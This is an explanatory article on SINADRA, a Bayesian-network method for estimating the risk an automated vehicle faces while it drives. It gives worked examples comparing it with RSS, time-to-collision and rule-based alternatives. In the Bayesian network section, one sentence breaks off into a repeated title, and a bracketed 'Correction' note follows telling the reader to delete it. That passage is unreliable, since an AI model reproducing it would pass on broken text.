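# SINADRA: Jan Reich's approach to situation-aware dynamic risk assessment for automated vehicles

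## Why estimate risk while the vehicle is driving?

SINADRA, short for Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment, is a method for estimating the risk of an automated vehicle's current situation while it drives. Jan Reich of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) and Mario Trapp of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS), both in Germany, proposed it in September 2020. A year later, Reich and four co-authors published an open-source Python component that implements it. Risk here means the probability of harm combined with its severity. SINADRA is distinctive because it bases that probability on features of the scene, such as a pedestrian waiting at a crossing, that indicate another driver is likely to brake or change lane before the car's motion shows it. Reich's other work at IESE also deals with safety checks during operation, including risk models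 for mobile robots that share a floor with human workers.

*SINADRA* (Reich and Trapp, 2020) starts from a criticism of the usual practice of assessing a vehicle's risk at design time. Engineers cannot know then which traffic the vehicle will meet, so they assume the worst case, and the vehicle always drives as if it were in that case.

### Risk analysis at design time

Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for failures of electrical and electronic systems, engineers list the hazards that these failures could cause, such as unwanted steering, and rate each one on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, is the probability of being in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is the ability of the people involved to avoid the harm by reacting in time. Engineers use a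 table to convert the three ratings into an integrity level from A to D, where D requires the most rigour; milder combinations need only ordinary quality management. For a failure that can kill and that nobody can control, the level rises from A to D as exposure increases from very low to high.

The Volpe National Transportation Systems Center applied this procedure to automated lane centring, and to the steering and braking systems it relies on, for the US road-safety regulator. Its analysts examined 48 operational scenarios for lane centring and 201 for hydraulic brakes, and gave each hazard the worst level that any scenario produced. For vehicles that need no human driver, they also assumed the worst controllability, C3, because such a vehicle may have no steering wheel or pedals.

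For a steering motor, this caution mostly adds engineering effort, but applying it to how the vehicle drives can also make the vehicle less appealing to use. A safe following distance is far longer on an icy hill than on a flat, dry road, and Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) concluded in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that using a single worst-case distance for both is unlikely to produce a car that people want to use. Fraunhofer IESE also sees a key challenge in keeping such vehicles safe without limiting speed and comfort so much that people no longer accept them. Worst-case assumptions also reduce availability. If its designers assumed fast, dense traffic, a vehicle with a degraded sensor may have to stop wherever it is, even though it could have driven home slowly along an empty street. Weiss and Trapp (2019) argued in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*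 that strict worst-case assumptions make it impossible to develop autonomous systems at reasonable cost.

Patrik Feth raised a second objection to design-time analysis in *Dynamic Behavior Risk Assessment for Autonomous Systems*, a 2020 dissertation from Reich's institute. He argued that a vehicle in an open environment will meet situations nobody thought of, so engineers cannot analyse all of its behaviour in advance. On this view, design-time analysis may be too strict in most situations and still miss a dangerous one.

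### What a worst case costs on the road

Two cars are travelling in a single lane at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 15 m apart. The rear car is automated. How much room should it keep behind the front car?

The best-known formal answer is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for safe distances and responses that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, worked out at the company Mobileye. The first of its five rules is not to hit anyone from behind. To make that precise, they supposed that the front car brakes as hard as it can, that the rear car is speeding up at that very moment and goes on doing so until it reacts, and that it then brakes only moderately. The rear car must still stop in time. The minimum gap d follows from the two stopping distances:

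d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its greatest acceleration during that time, b is the least braking it will then apply, and B is the hardest braking expected of the front car. A negative result counts as zero. If the gap falls below d, the rear car must brake by at least b after the response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again.

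Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which accompanies an open-source RSS library, suggests cautious starting values: a response time of 1 s, acceleration of 3.5 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one. For the two cars above, the required gap is then 20 + 1.75 + 69.0 − 25, or about 66 m. More than 20 m of that comes from assuming that the rear car might be accelerating. Intel considered dropping this assumption for cars that don't intend to speed up but decided against it, partly because the library would then need to account for every unintended acceleration, such as rolling down a slope. Modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s², and using that value for the front car increases the required gap to 74 m.

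A gap of 15 m at this speed is well below the 36 m required by the German rule of thumb that Intel cites (half the speedometer reading in metres). The scene therefore doesn't show that RSS is wrong to classify the gap as unsafe. RSS is more open to dispute for gaps between 36 m and 66 m, where many human drivers would feel safe but the formula requires braking. Intel itself warns that a wide margin between the assumed best and worst braking makes it impossible to take part in dense traffic.

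Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognised this trade-off. They wrote that driving would become impossible if drivers had to allow for every extreme action by others, and they wanted regulators to settle on reasonable values, with different ones for wet or icy roads if necessary. But the values normally stay fixed once the designers have chosen them. Koopman and colleagues also found that even with cautious values the formula misses some crashes, because it compares only where the two cars would stop. A rear car with much better brakes can hit the front car midway through the manoeuvre even though its computed stopping point is behind the front car's.

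### Assessing the situation as it happens

Dynamic risk assessment (DRA) means estimating the risk of the current situation during operation instead of fixing it at design time. The idea was circulating at the Fraunhofer institutes before SINADRA. *Towards safety-awareness and dynamic safety management* (Trapp, Schneider and Weiss, 2018) had proposed that systems carry models of their own safety and use them while running. At IESE, DRA later became part of dynamic risk management, in which a system assesses both its risk and its capabilities and adapts its behaviour to both.

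In *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) break DRA into three tasks. The designers decide which features of the situation the vehicle should observe. The vehicle projects those features into the future under some set of assumptions, then rates the risk of the projected situation. Each task still needs engineering at design time. But because the vehicle estimates risk while driving, it can tolerate a fault while the risk is low, or slow down before the risk rises. It could also adjust the RSS parameters to the situation. Schneider and colleagues suggest this because human drivers often break the RSS distances in ordinary traffic, and because overly cautious manoeuvres do not necessarily make driving safer.

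Time-to-collision (TTC) is about the simplest way to carry out all three tasks. The vehicle observes the gap and the two speeds, assumes that both speeds stay constant, and rates the situation by the time left until impact, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. With both cars at 20 m/s, the gap is not closing, so the TTC is infinite. If the front car brakes at 4 m/s², then one second later its speed is 16 m/s, the gap has shrunk to 13 m, and the TTC is 3.25 s. An enhanced version of the metric assumes constant acceleration instead. It drops to 2.7 s as soon as the braking begins, but until then it is also infinite.

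If a pedestrian is at a crossing ahead of the front car, a human driver in the rear car would expect the front car to brake and would lift off the accelerator. Neither version of TTC has changed, because no car has changed its speed yet. Losing one second of warning matters, because at 20 m/s the rear car travels 20 m in that time, which is more than the whole gap.

Feth's work at IESE shows why a research group might nonetheless base DRA on distance and speed alone. In *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Vehicles of Higher Automation Levels by Deep Learning* (2018), Feth, Akram and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate risk from camera images. They used 106,170 images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, after removing faulty ones, and labelled each with a risk value calculated from the game's data. They based the label on time headway, which is the distance to the nearest vehicle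 ahead divided by the subject car's speed. They inverted the headway so that a higher number meant more risk, capped the result at 20 and scaled it to between 0 and 1. The two cars 15 m apart have a headway of 0.75 s and would score about 0.07.

That score would be the same with or without the pedestrian, because the label the network learned to reproduce took no account of crossings, kerbs or people, even though the input images could show them. Feth and colleagues knew that their metric was crude and that it overstated risk, since it treats the other car as stationary. They chose it because better metrics rate most scenes as harmless, so training on them would have taken far more images. On test images the mean squared error was 0.0147, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.12 on the 0-to-1 scale. In one scene that they show, the network gave 0.39 where the correct value was 0.75.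 They presented the work as a proof of concept.

Feth's more ambitious dissertation set out a taxonomy of DRA and rated collision risks with metrics for severity and controllability, two of the quantities that engineers otherwise rate at design time. Schneider and colleagues explain that these metrics had to work in many different situations, so they left out whatever is specific to one situation: road structure, lighting, weather, traffic rules and the way road users react to each other. A metric that depends on a zebra crossing, for example, is of little use on a motorway. Omitting these features was a reasonable way to keep the metrics general, but a human driver would have used them to foresee the braking. Schneider and colleagues describe SINADRA as the extension of Feth's work that includes them.

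### A Bayesian network with two variables

Including them raises a difficulty that TTC does not have. The pedestrian makes it likely, but not certain, that the front driver will brake, because the driver may not have noticed the pedestrian, or the pedestrian may be waiting for a friend. The vehicle has to infer one uncertain thing from another, and Reich and Trapp chose Bayesian networks to do this.

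A Bayesian network is a graph of variables in which each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that directly influence it. The smallest useful network for the two cars has two variables, "pedestrian at the crossing" and "front car brakes in the next few seconds", with an arrow from the first to the second. The second variable is a behaviour intent, which is a manoeuvre that another road user may be about to make. In this example, with invented numbers, a pedestrian is at the crossing 10% of the time, and the front car brakes with probability 60% if a pedestrian is there and 5% if not.

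Before the rear car knows anything about the crossing, it adds up the two ways in which braking can come about:

P(brakes) = 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.105

Once the rear car's camera detects the pedestrian, the probability rises from 10.5% to 60%, which the car reads from the table. Both cars are still moving at 20 m/s.

Bayes' rule lets the same network run against the direction of the arrow. Suppose a van is in front and hides the crossing, and its brake lights come on. The rear car can then infer something about what it cannot see:

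P(pedestrian | brakes) = (0.60 × 0.10) / 0.105 ≈ 0.57

The numerator is the probability that a pedestrian is there and the van brakes, and the denominator is the probability that the van brakes for any reason. Seeing the van brake raises the probability of a hidden pedestrian from 10% to 57%.

With two variables a person could do this on paper, and the graph earns its keep when there are more. A full table of joint probabilities for ten yes-or-no variables needs 1,023 separate numbers. If no variable has more than two direct influences, the network needs at most 40, and an engineer can look at each one and ask whether it is plausible. The saving depends on leaving out the right arrows. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025)

 

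[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. Delete it from "*Safety integrity framework*" onward and continue with the text below.]

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes such networks as a common method of risk assessment, and warns that a simplified network can be inaccurate when several probabilities depend on the same variable. Rain is a likely example, since it may change both how many people are on foot and how early drivers brake.

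### The gap that the 2020 paper set out to fill

Reich and Trapp criticized earlier dynamic risk assessment (DRA) because it did not use the knowledge of the environment that human drivers use, and because it was not based on systematic methods of assurance at design time.

The first criticism fits TTC and Feth's metrics well but is too broad for the whole field, because RSS, which Schneider and colleagues count among DRA techniques, has rules about right of way and limited visibility. Reich, Wellstein and colleagues (2021) are more careful in *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment*, where they say that current techniques "typically" predict what others will do from their observed motion, whereas SINADRA uses causal factors that indicate a change of behaviour before it occurs.

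The second criticism is harder to answer, and it applies to SINADRA as much as to its predecessors. With RSS, engineers can prove that the rear car will not hit the front one as long as the assumed limits hold, but they cannot prove this from a 60% chance of braking. For this reason, Koopman and colleagues chose not to put probability distributions into the RSS equations. They proposed dividing the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is designed to work, into small regions, proving safety inside each, and using probability only to estimate which region the vehicle is in. Reich and Trapp use probability in the risk estimate itself, aiming to balance the remaining risk against driving performance, especially when conditions are better than the worst case. The estimate is only as reliable as the probabilities in the network's tables, so their paper outlines a process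 for building and assuring the networks as well as a method for using them.

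## How does SINADRA turn a traffic situation into a risk estimate?

The Python component that Reich and colleagues published in 2021 works in four stages. It detects what class of situation the vehicle is in, uses a Bayesian network to predict what another road user may do next, generates a distribution of trajectories that could follow, and rates the risk. They demonstrated it in the driving simulator CARLA by estimating the risk that the vehicle ahead brakes.

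The abstract of their paper lists the stages but not the network's variables, the motion model or the risk metric. The worked example below therefore uses invented probabilities and textbook mechanics, and none of its numbers come from the component.

### From the scene to a probability of braking

The first stage uses what the vehicle perceives of its surroundings to identify the situation class, a type of traffic situation for which engineers have built its own risk model. Examples might be following another car towards a pedestrian crossing or joining a motorway.

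Because of this stage, the vehicle gets a useful estimate only in situations that some model covers. In the 2024 dissertation *Learning-based Dynamic Risk Indicators (LADRI) for Risk Prediction in Automated Driving Systems*, Patel judged that SINADRA may not adequately capture complex interactions at intersections or accurately predict what pedestrians intend. Pedestrians matter even when the vehicle is only following another car, since the driver in front reacts to them. A wrong class is also hard to notice afterwards, because the next stage would run an unsuitable network and still output a probability for every intent.

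That second stage takes the observed features of the situation and outputs a probability for each behaviour intent. Consider again the two cars travelling at 20 m/s, 15 m apart. The intent is now narrower than before: the front car brakes hard, as opposed to braking at all. Its cause is a pedestrian who actually crosses, as opposed to one who stands at the crossing. Suppose the front driver brakes hard with probability 0.6 if a pedestrian crosses and 0.02 if nobody does. With nobody in view, the rear car puts the probability of a crossing at 0.01:

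P(hard braking) = 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 0.026

Then its camera picks up someone walking towards the kerb, and the probability of a crossing rises to 0.2:

P(hard braking) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.136

The probability of hard braking is now five times as high, although nobody has stepped onto the road yet.

The two results depend mainly on different entries in the network's table. When nobody is in view, more than three quarters of the probability comes from the 0.02 entry, which covers every other reason a driver might brake hard. Once the pedestrian approaches, almost nine tenths comes from the 0.6 entry. A network could therefore be accurate on empty streets and badly wrong near crossings, or the reverse.

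### From braking to a collision

An intent such as "hard braking" covers a range of decelerations, and whether the cars collide depends on which one the driver chooses. The third stage therefore converts the predicted intents into a distribution of trajectories, meaning a set of possible movements with a probability for each.

Time-to-collision (TTC) rests on one deterministic assumption, constant speed. Assumptions about how others will move can also be probabilistic, as the University of Hull and Fraunhofer IESE point out in *D4.1 Safety Analysis Concept and Methodology for EDDI development* (2021), written for SESAME, a European project on multi-robot systems. A distribution of trajectories is a probabilistic assumption.

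Take one possible trajectory first. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after 25 m. The rear car responds after 0.5 s, in which time it covers 10 m, and then brakes at 6 m/s², which takes another 33.3 m. To stop in time it needs a gap of

10 + 33.3 − 25 = 18.3 m

With a gap of only 15 m, the rear car is 3.3 m short of the distance it needs to stop. It hits the front car, which has already stopped, at √(2 × 6 × 3.33) ≈ 6.3 m/s, or about 23 km/h.

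The front driver might brake less sharply, though. Suppose hard braking means 6 m/s² with probability 0.3, 7 m/s² with probability 0.4, and 8 m/s² with probability 0.3. The rear car then needs gaps of 10.0 m, 14.8 m and 18.3 m, respectively. Only the last is longer than the actual gap, so the probability of a collision given hard braking is 0.3.

If the component used a single typical trajectory at 7 m/s², it would predict that the rear car stops with about 25 cm to spare and estimate a collision probability of zero. The risk comes from less likely trajectories, which an average leaves out.

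### Adding up the risk

The last stage takes the trajectories and outputs a risk. In general form:

Risk = Σ P(intent | observed situation) × P(collision | intent) × severity

The sum covers all the intents in the model, and severity means the harm from the collisions that each intent would lead to. In the example, gentle braking and steady driving add nothing because the rear car can cope with both from 15 m, so only hard braking contributes. Suppose an impact at 6.3 m/s scores 5 on a severity scale where a fatal crash scores 100.

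| | Nobody in view | Pedestrian approaching |
|---|---|---|
| P(crossing) | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| P(hard braking) | 0.026 | 0.136 |
| P(collision given hard braking) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| P(collision) | 0.008 | 0.041 |
| Risk (P(collision) × 5) | 0.04 | 0.20 |

TTC and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) each give the same result in both columns. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that RSS classes a situation between two vehicles as dangerous when the lengthwise and sideways distances are both too short. Both distances are too short here, with or without a pedestrian.

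The formula is general, so engineers still have to choose a specific risk metric. According to SESAME, risk metrics differ greatly between applications, and engineers must explicitly model how the predicted situation relates to both probability and severity. One of its examples is Time-To-Critical-Collision-Probability, which, as its name suggests, measures how soon the probability of a collision will become critical. Patel describes SINADRA's own metrics as probabilistic, which is consistent with the formula but doesn't identify a particular metric.

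*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* uses a similar product in design-time analysis. It calculates the risk of a hazardous behaviour by multiplying how often a scenario occurs, the probability of the behaviour in that scenario, and the probability that a collision follows. The hazardous behaviour is the automated vehicle's own, such as braking too weakly behind a truck, whereas SINADRA's intents are those of other road users. Scenario frequency also drops out at runtime, because the vehicle is already in the scenario.

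The framework makes the collision probability depend on the scenario as well as on the behaviour, and the formula above should do the same. On a wet road, the rear car takes longer to stop whatever the front driver intends, so a collision probability calculated for dry roads would be too low.

### What the vehicle does with the estimate

SINADRA is a runtime monitor that operates beside the main driving function. According to Schneider and colleagues, it outputs a risk classification for particular unsafe behaviour intents, which the vehicle can use to adjust its driving parameters. Other methods use risk estimates at different points. Some give the path planner constraints, such as a speed limit or areas of the map to avoid, while others, including RSS, check a path after the planner has produced it.

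Reich and Trapp placed the monitor inside a larger architecture for adaptive safety management. In Fraunhofer IESE's later scheme, dynamic risk management, the vehicle repeatedly monitors the situation, analyses it, plans a response and carries it out. The analysis consists of dynamic risk assessment, which covers the world outside the vehicle, and dynamic capability assessment, which covers what the vehicle can currently do given the state of its sensors, its components and the weather.

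The example shows why the vehicle needs both. If a degraded sensor lengthens the rear car's response time from 0.5 s to 1 s, the gaps it needs for the three strengths of braking rise to 20.0 m, 24.8 m and 28.3 m. All are longer than the actual gap of 15 m, so any hard braking ends in a collision. With the pedestrian approaching, the probability of a collision rises from 4.1% to 13.6%, although nothing outside the vehicle has changed. At the hardest braking, the closing speed on impact also rises, from 6.3 m/s to 10.4 m/s.

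IESE handles the capability half with conditional safety certificates (ConSerts), runtime models that specify which safety guarantees a system gives under which conditions. Safety engineers write them at design time in simple Boolean logic, and experts check them before use. Schneider and colleagues illustrate them with a baler that controls the speed of the tractor pulling it. The baler's manufacturer doesn't know in advance how dependable another company's tractor or sensors will be, so the connected machines work out their guarantees during operation, and the baler can set its maximum speed accordingly.

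In SESAME, risk assessment determines which safety goals matter in the current situation and how rigorously the system must meet them. The ConSerts determine which guarantees the system can give. If those guarantees fall short, the system has to change what it is doing.

For the rear car, the simplest change is to slow down. Going from 20 to 18 m/s at a comfortable 1 m/s² takes two seconds, during which the gap grows from 15 m to 17 m. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², and the rear car's response time is back to 0.5 s, the rear car needs a gap of only 11 m. It now avoids a collision at all three braking strengths. This only works if the warning comes before the front car brakes.

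Schneider and colleagues suggest that the vehicle could also adjust its RSS parameters during the drive, using the current results of both assessments. They don't specify which parameters should change or by how much. Developers can already tune these parameters to what society expects in the place where the vehicle will drive, as *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) explains.

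Intel's cautious starting values require a gap of about 66 m at 20 m/s. If the vehicle lowered the maximum braking it assumes for the front car from 8 to 6 m/s² on a quiet road, the required gap would fall to about 57 m. It would return to 8 m/s² when a pedestrian appeared. With the lower value, the RSS proof holds only if the front car doesn't brake harder than 6 m/s².

Low risk can also justify continuing to operate with a fault. SESAME describes a drone that strays from its planned path because of an internal failure. The drone can only collide if something is nearby, so it may not need to abandon its mission in empty air.

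### Why a low estimate is the more dangerous error

A vehicle designed for the worst case has a safety margin even without a risk monitor. If the monitor overestimates the risk, the vehicle drives as cautiously as it would have without the monitor, or somewhat more so, but an underestimate removes part of the margin when the vehicle needs it.

Suppose the rear car slows down whenever it estimates the probability of a collision at more than 2%. If it wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will cross and slows from 20 m/s to 18 m/s for ten seconds, it ends up 20 m behind where it would have been and arrives about one second later. If a parked van hides a real pedestrian from its camera, it estimates the probability at 0.8% when a better-informed estimate would be 4.1%. It then stays at 20 m/s, 15 m behind the car in front, and may also accept the degraded sensor.

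If the monitor always overestimated risk, it would be of little use. But a single underestimate is worse than a single overestimate, because it can cause a crash, while an overestimate usually causes only a short delay.

The same asymmetry appears in *Multi-Partner Project*, where Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues (2025) used SINADRA for drones that search for people after a disaster. When the drones' software is unsure whether it has detected everyone, SINADRA estimates how critical a missed person would be. If the result is high, the drones scan the area again immediately, and if it is low, they move on. An estimate that is too low may leave someone behind, which is worse than the flying time and battery charge wasted when it is too high.

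As a precaution, Schneider and colleagues propose that the vehicle rate the risk as high when it is uncertain about what its sensors perceive. In the example, if the camera data only narrow the probability of a crossing to between 0.01 and 0.2, the vehicle would use 0.2. They add that the same uncertainty could also lower the capability assessment, so designers have to decide carefully how much of it each assessment should account for. Otherwise the vehicle might respond twice to the same blurred image.

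This precaution helps only when the vehicle detects its own uncertainty, and a camera with a clear view of a parked van may report none. Schneider and colleagues therefore keep a last layer of conventional safety mechanisms beneath dynamic risk management, and this layer is responsible for safety. RSS could serve as such a layer, but if the risk estimate is used to adjust its parameters, a falsely low estimate could also shorten the RSS distance and so weaken the check that should catch the error. One way to avoid this would be to let the estimate lengthen the distance freely but never shorten it below a fixed minimum, although this would sacrifice some of the performance that the estimate was meant to gain.

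## How are the models built, and can they be relied on for safety?

In the worked example, the driver in front has a 0.6 probability of braking hard for a crossing pedestrian. Using the network in a real vehicle would require evidence for that number and for the decision to include pedestrians. Reich and Trapp intended their process for building and assuring networks to cover different operational design domains (ODDs).

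SESAME sets out what evidence a trustworthy monitor needs. Engineers should derive its features from a systematic hazard analysis, demonstrate that the assumptions behind its predictions are valid, and argue that its risk metric suits the risks in question. For the two cars, engineers might start the hazard analysis from a rear-end collision and ask what makes a front driver brake hard. They would then add pedestrians, red lights and merging cars to the network as causes. But they can't tell from this analysis whether the right probability is 0.6 or 0.3. For that, they need recordings of real drivers at crossings, or the judgement of people who know how drivers behave there.

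Experts often draw the graph too, because learning its structure from data takes even more data than learning the probabilities, according to Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*. In a related project, described in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) used hazard analysis and fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes, to find the operating conditions that matter. Their Bayesian network combines those conditions with the uncertainty of the vehicle's perception.

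### Filling in the tables

A variable's table needs one set of probabilities for every combination of its parents, the variables that directly influence it. Drury and colleagues give the number of probabilities as:

N = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ) × (c − 1)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the numbers of states that the n parents can take, and c is the number of states of the variable itself. If every variable is yes or no, N is 2ⁿ, so a variable with two parents needs 4 probabilities and one with ten parents needs 1,024. If the braking variable had four levels of strength instead of two states, it would need 3,072 probabilities with ten yes-or-no parents.

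No expert can give 1,024 considered answers to questions such as how likely hard braking is when it is dark and raining, a pedestrian is crossing, the light is green and no bus is at the stop. Filling in the table from data alone is not much easier. Suppose each of ten features is present 10% of the time, independently of the others. A row with three particular features present and the other seven absent then applies to about one in 2,100 situations. Estimating a probability near 0.02 to within 0.01 takes roughly 750 examples, so this one row would need about 1.6 million recorded situations.

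Engineers can combine the two sources by treating an expert's judgement as if it were earlier observations. If an expert puts the probability of hard braking during a crossing at 0.6, engineers might count that as 20 observed crossings, 12 of them with hard braking. If recordings then add five crossings, one of them with hard braking, the combined estimate is 13/25, or 0.52. The recordings alone would give 0.2, but from only five crossings. Most modellers rely on experts to some degree. Drury and colleagues cite a review of 69 environmental risk models, of which 59 used expert judgement, 18 of them without learning anything from data.

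The other remedy is to change the graph so that it needs fewer numbers. Engineers can remove a yes-or-no parent that has little influence, which halves the table. They can also group parents. If four of the ten are rain, ice, standing water and fallen leaves, a new variable, "slippery road", can replace all four, and the braking table shrinks to 128 entries. The network then treats rain and ice alike, so it can no longer represent that rain also makes a pedestrian harder to see.

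A noisy-OR model goes further and needs only ten numbers for ten parents. It assumes that each cause can trigger the effect independently of the others. If a pedestrian alone leads to hard braking with probability 0.6 and a merging car alone with probability 0.3, both together give 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72. However, the basic form gives a probability of zero when none of the listed causes is present. In the worked example that entry was 0.02, which mattered most when nobody was in view. Modellers can add a number for unlisted causes, but a noisy-OR still cannot represent a feature that makes braking less likely.

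### Learning from motorway recordings

Motorway traffic is fairly uniform and easy to record, so it is a good source of data for learning the probabilities. Marc Wellstein, who co-wrote the 2021 component paper, built a Bayesian network to predict lane changes for his master's thesis at the Technical University of Kaiserslautern the same year. He used highD, a dataset of vehicle movements that drones recorded above German motorways. Schneider and colleagues cite the thesis as the design-time method for building SINADRA's prediction models with machine learning, but give no accuracy figures.

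*Vehicle Lane Change Prediction based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings and Bayesian Inference* (2023), another group's work on the same recordings, reports an F1 score of 97.95% two seconds before a lane change and 93.60% three seconds before. The F1 score combines the share of predicted lane changes that happened with the share of actual lane changes that the model predicted. The model's inputs include time-to-collision with the surrounding vehicles, so the result doesn't show how well context alone would predict lane changes.

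A high F1 score would not be enough for SINADRA, because the score only counts yes-or-no predictions. If a network gives lane changes a probability of 0.6 in situations where drivers change lane 95% of the time, it would predict "yes" each time and score well, but a risk estimate based on its output would be more than a third too low.

The recordings also contain mostly ordinary driving. Manzour, Ballardini and colleagues (2025) note that research has concentrated on predicting safe lane changes. They took their safe examples from highD but had to collect the risky ones in the CARLA simulator. A risk monitor is most useful for abrupt manoeuvres, but for these, developers have to choose between a few real examples and many simulated ones, which depend on how the simulator's vehicles behave.

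### Moving to another operational design domain

A network that engineers have assured for German motorways may be wrong for a Japanese city. In 2023 Reich and co-authors published a concept for identifying which parts of a safety analysis need attention when the operational design domain (ODD) changes. Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* describes three uses: gradually enlarging a small ODD, taking a system to another country, and moving it to another field, such as from a warehouse to public roads.

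The method links each element of the environment to the hazards and safety requirements that depend on it. Engineers compare two operational design domains (ODDs) using shared abstract concepts, such as "Humans at Risk", which could cover both a warehouse worker and a pedestrian. An algorithm then lists the elements and requirements that the engineers need to recheck, so they don't have to repeat the whole analysis.

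This would solve only part of the problem for SINADRA. The requirement to protect people at a crossing carries over from one country to another, but the 0.6 may not, because drivers in the new country may give way less often. Engineers could use the links to find the affected table, but they would then have to collect new data to fill it. Schneider and colleagues describe the work as first steps towards connecting a risk model to a model of its ODD.

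### Problems that the developers consider unsolved

Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that finding the relevant risk factors and defining a criterion that combines them to separate safe situations from unsafe ones remain unsolved challenges. The criterion also has to work over different time horizons, from braking in the next second to choosing a route.

The threshold in the earlier example, where the rear car slowed down when the probability of collision exceeded 2%, shows why such a criterion is hard to define. European rules require manufacturers to set their own acceptance criteria. However, *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024), which Reich co-authored, observes that nobody has concisely defined what level of risk is unreasonable for an automated vehicle.

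One option is to require fewer injuries per hour than human drivers cause. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes how BMW assured its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, illustrates this with 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours of manual driving, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Suppose that one in 1,000 low-speed collisions causes such an injury. A situation just below the 2% threshold then has an injury probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵. To stay within the target, the car could encounter such a situation at most once every 133 hours, even if it faced no other risk. Whether 2% is a safe threshold therefore depends on how often the vehicle encounters such situations, which the runtime estimate leaves out.

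If the vehicle treats every uncertain image as high risk, it may react constantly, because the estimated uncertainty of a neural network's output is often high. Schneider and colleagues mention combining estimates from successive moments as one way to reduce these reactions. *Taxonomy of Safe Uncertainty Handling in the Context of Dynamic Risk Management* (2024) also covers this conflict between a system's usefulness and its safety.

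The hardest problem is safety integrity, the probability that a safety function works as intended when the vehicle needs it. Salem and colleagues distinguish this from how much risk the function removes when it works. In the example, slowing from 20 to 18 m/s prevents the collision at every braking strength in the model, so the measure is effective. Its integrity depends on how reliably the monitor triggers it. Conventional software testing can show that the program multiplies its probabilities correctly, but even a bug-free program will give a wrong answer if the 0.6 should have been 0.9. Schneider and colleagues call it an open research question whether safety measures for AI-based models can be as effective as those for ordinary software. They expect far less difficulty with the Boolean logic of conditional safety certificates.

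### How much the protective layers can guarantee

Schneider and colleagues therefore leave responsibility for safety with the conventional last layer. Ideally, the risk model and the simpler, rule-based layers beneath it would work so well that the last layer rarely had to act.

This was also the idea behind LOPAAS (Layers of Protection Architecture for Autonomous Systems), which Fraunhofer IESE, Fraunhofer IKS and the University of York launched in 2021. According to Fraunhofer's *On the road with autonomous vehicles* (2023), IESE contributed dynamic risk management, IKS worked on detecting situations and monitoring the uncertainty of that detection, and York worked on the safety argument. The team used causal Bayesian networks, and in August 2023 it was still adapting the method to complex traffic. By July 2024 the project had developed its architecture, according to Driving Vision News'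 *Lopaas* (2024).

The layered design is convincing as long as the risk model can only add caution. If the model may also relax the parameters of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a wrong estimate can lead to a crash even when the RSS software works correctly. Suppose the model rates a road as quiet, and the vehicle therefore assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² and keeps a distance of 57 m instead of 66 m. The front car then brakes at 8 m/s². If the rear car does what RSS allows, accelerating for a second and then braking at only 4 m/s², it needs about 8 m more to stop than it has and hits the stationary front car at roughly 29 km/h.

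A fixed minimum distance would prevent this, but engineers would have to justify that minimum at design time for every situation in the ODD, so it would again be a worst-case assumption, though perhaps a milder one. If the minimum were the full 66 m, SINADRA could still make the car slow down early for a pedestrian to avoid hard braking, but it could not let the car follow more closely on a quiet road.

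The layers may also fail together, because the main driving function and the risk assessment use the same perception in the architecture that Schneider and colleagues propose. An RSS check inside the driving function would therefore miss any vehicle that the risk model misses.

An example in BMW's framework shows how much the predicted risk depends on assuming that sensors fail independently. Three sensors watch for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. If their failures are independent, the predicted probability that the car fails to brake is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. But if fog blinded two sensors at once in one encounter out of 1,000, the real probability would be about 90 times higher, even though each sensor's count of misses could be the same.

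### Rules at runtime, or networks at design time

A vehicle could also assess risk during the drive without using probability tables. In *Shifting Risk Assessment from Design Time to Runtime for Highly Automated Vehicles*, Haupt (2025) presented STATUS (Safety-rules-based Runtime Risk Assessment for Automated Vehicles), a framework that starts from an extended hazard analysis that includes the moving objects around the vehicle. Engineers turn the results into a set of safety rules and an ontology, which is a formal description of the relevant objects and their relations. The vehicle applies the rules to the scene to infer the current risk. Haupt tried the framework on a motorway driving function in simulated scenarios.

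A STATUS rule like "a pedestrian near the crossing means high risk" needs no probability such as 0.6, and a safety reviewer can trace it directly to the hazard analysis. This makes STATUS easier to check than a large Bayesian network. However, the rule gives the same result whether drivers at that crossing brake hard for six pedestrians in ten or for one in ten. Both approaches also miss any hazard that the engineers overlooked, because STATUS will have no rule for it and SINADRA will have no variable.

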